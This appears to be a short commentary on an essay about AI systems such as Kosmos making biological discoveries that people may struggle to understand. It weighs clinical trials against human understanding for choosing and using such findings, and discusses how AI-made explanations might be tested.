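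This answer is only partly convincing. It works for any discovery that people can turn into a clinical trial, because a trial compares patients who get a drug with patients who don't, and that comparison is just as valid if an AI system proposed the drug for reasons nobody can follow.

Understanding still matters for deciding which trials to run. If agents propose 10,000 drugs and there is money for ten trials, people would normally choose among the drugs by asking which explanations make sense. An agent's record on earlier predictions could partly replace an explanation, but building that record takes trials too. Understanding also helps doctors anticipate harms too rare to show up in a trial.

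Many findings in biology, such as Kosmos's claim about why certain neurons become vulnerable with age, are explanations rather than treatments. People who couldn't understand that claim would have little use for it.

Kosmos already shows a mild form of the problem. Mitchener and colleagues say it tends to invent unusual measures that are often statistically sound but hard to interpret. Still, its diabetes score fits on one line, and a reader can see from that line what is wrong with the score. For now, biologists have much more trouble with the amount of work Kosmos produces than with how strange it is.

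The essay proposes new archives for findings made by AI, and systems designed to explain those findings to people. It doesn't recommend slowing down. An explanation from one of these systems could be clear and still leave out whatever made the original result hard to follow. A biologist could test the explanation by using it to predict the outcome of a new experiment, then running the experiment.
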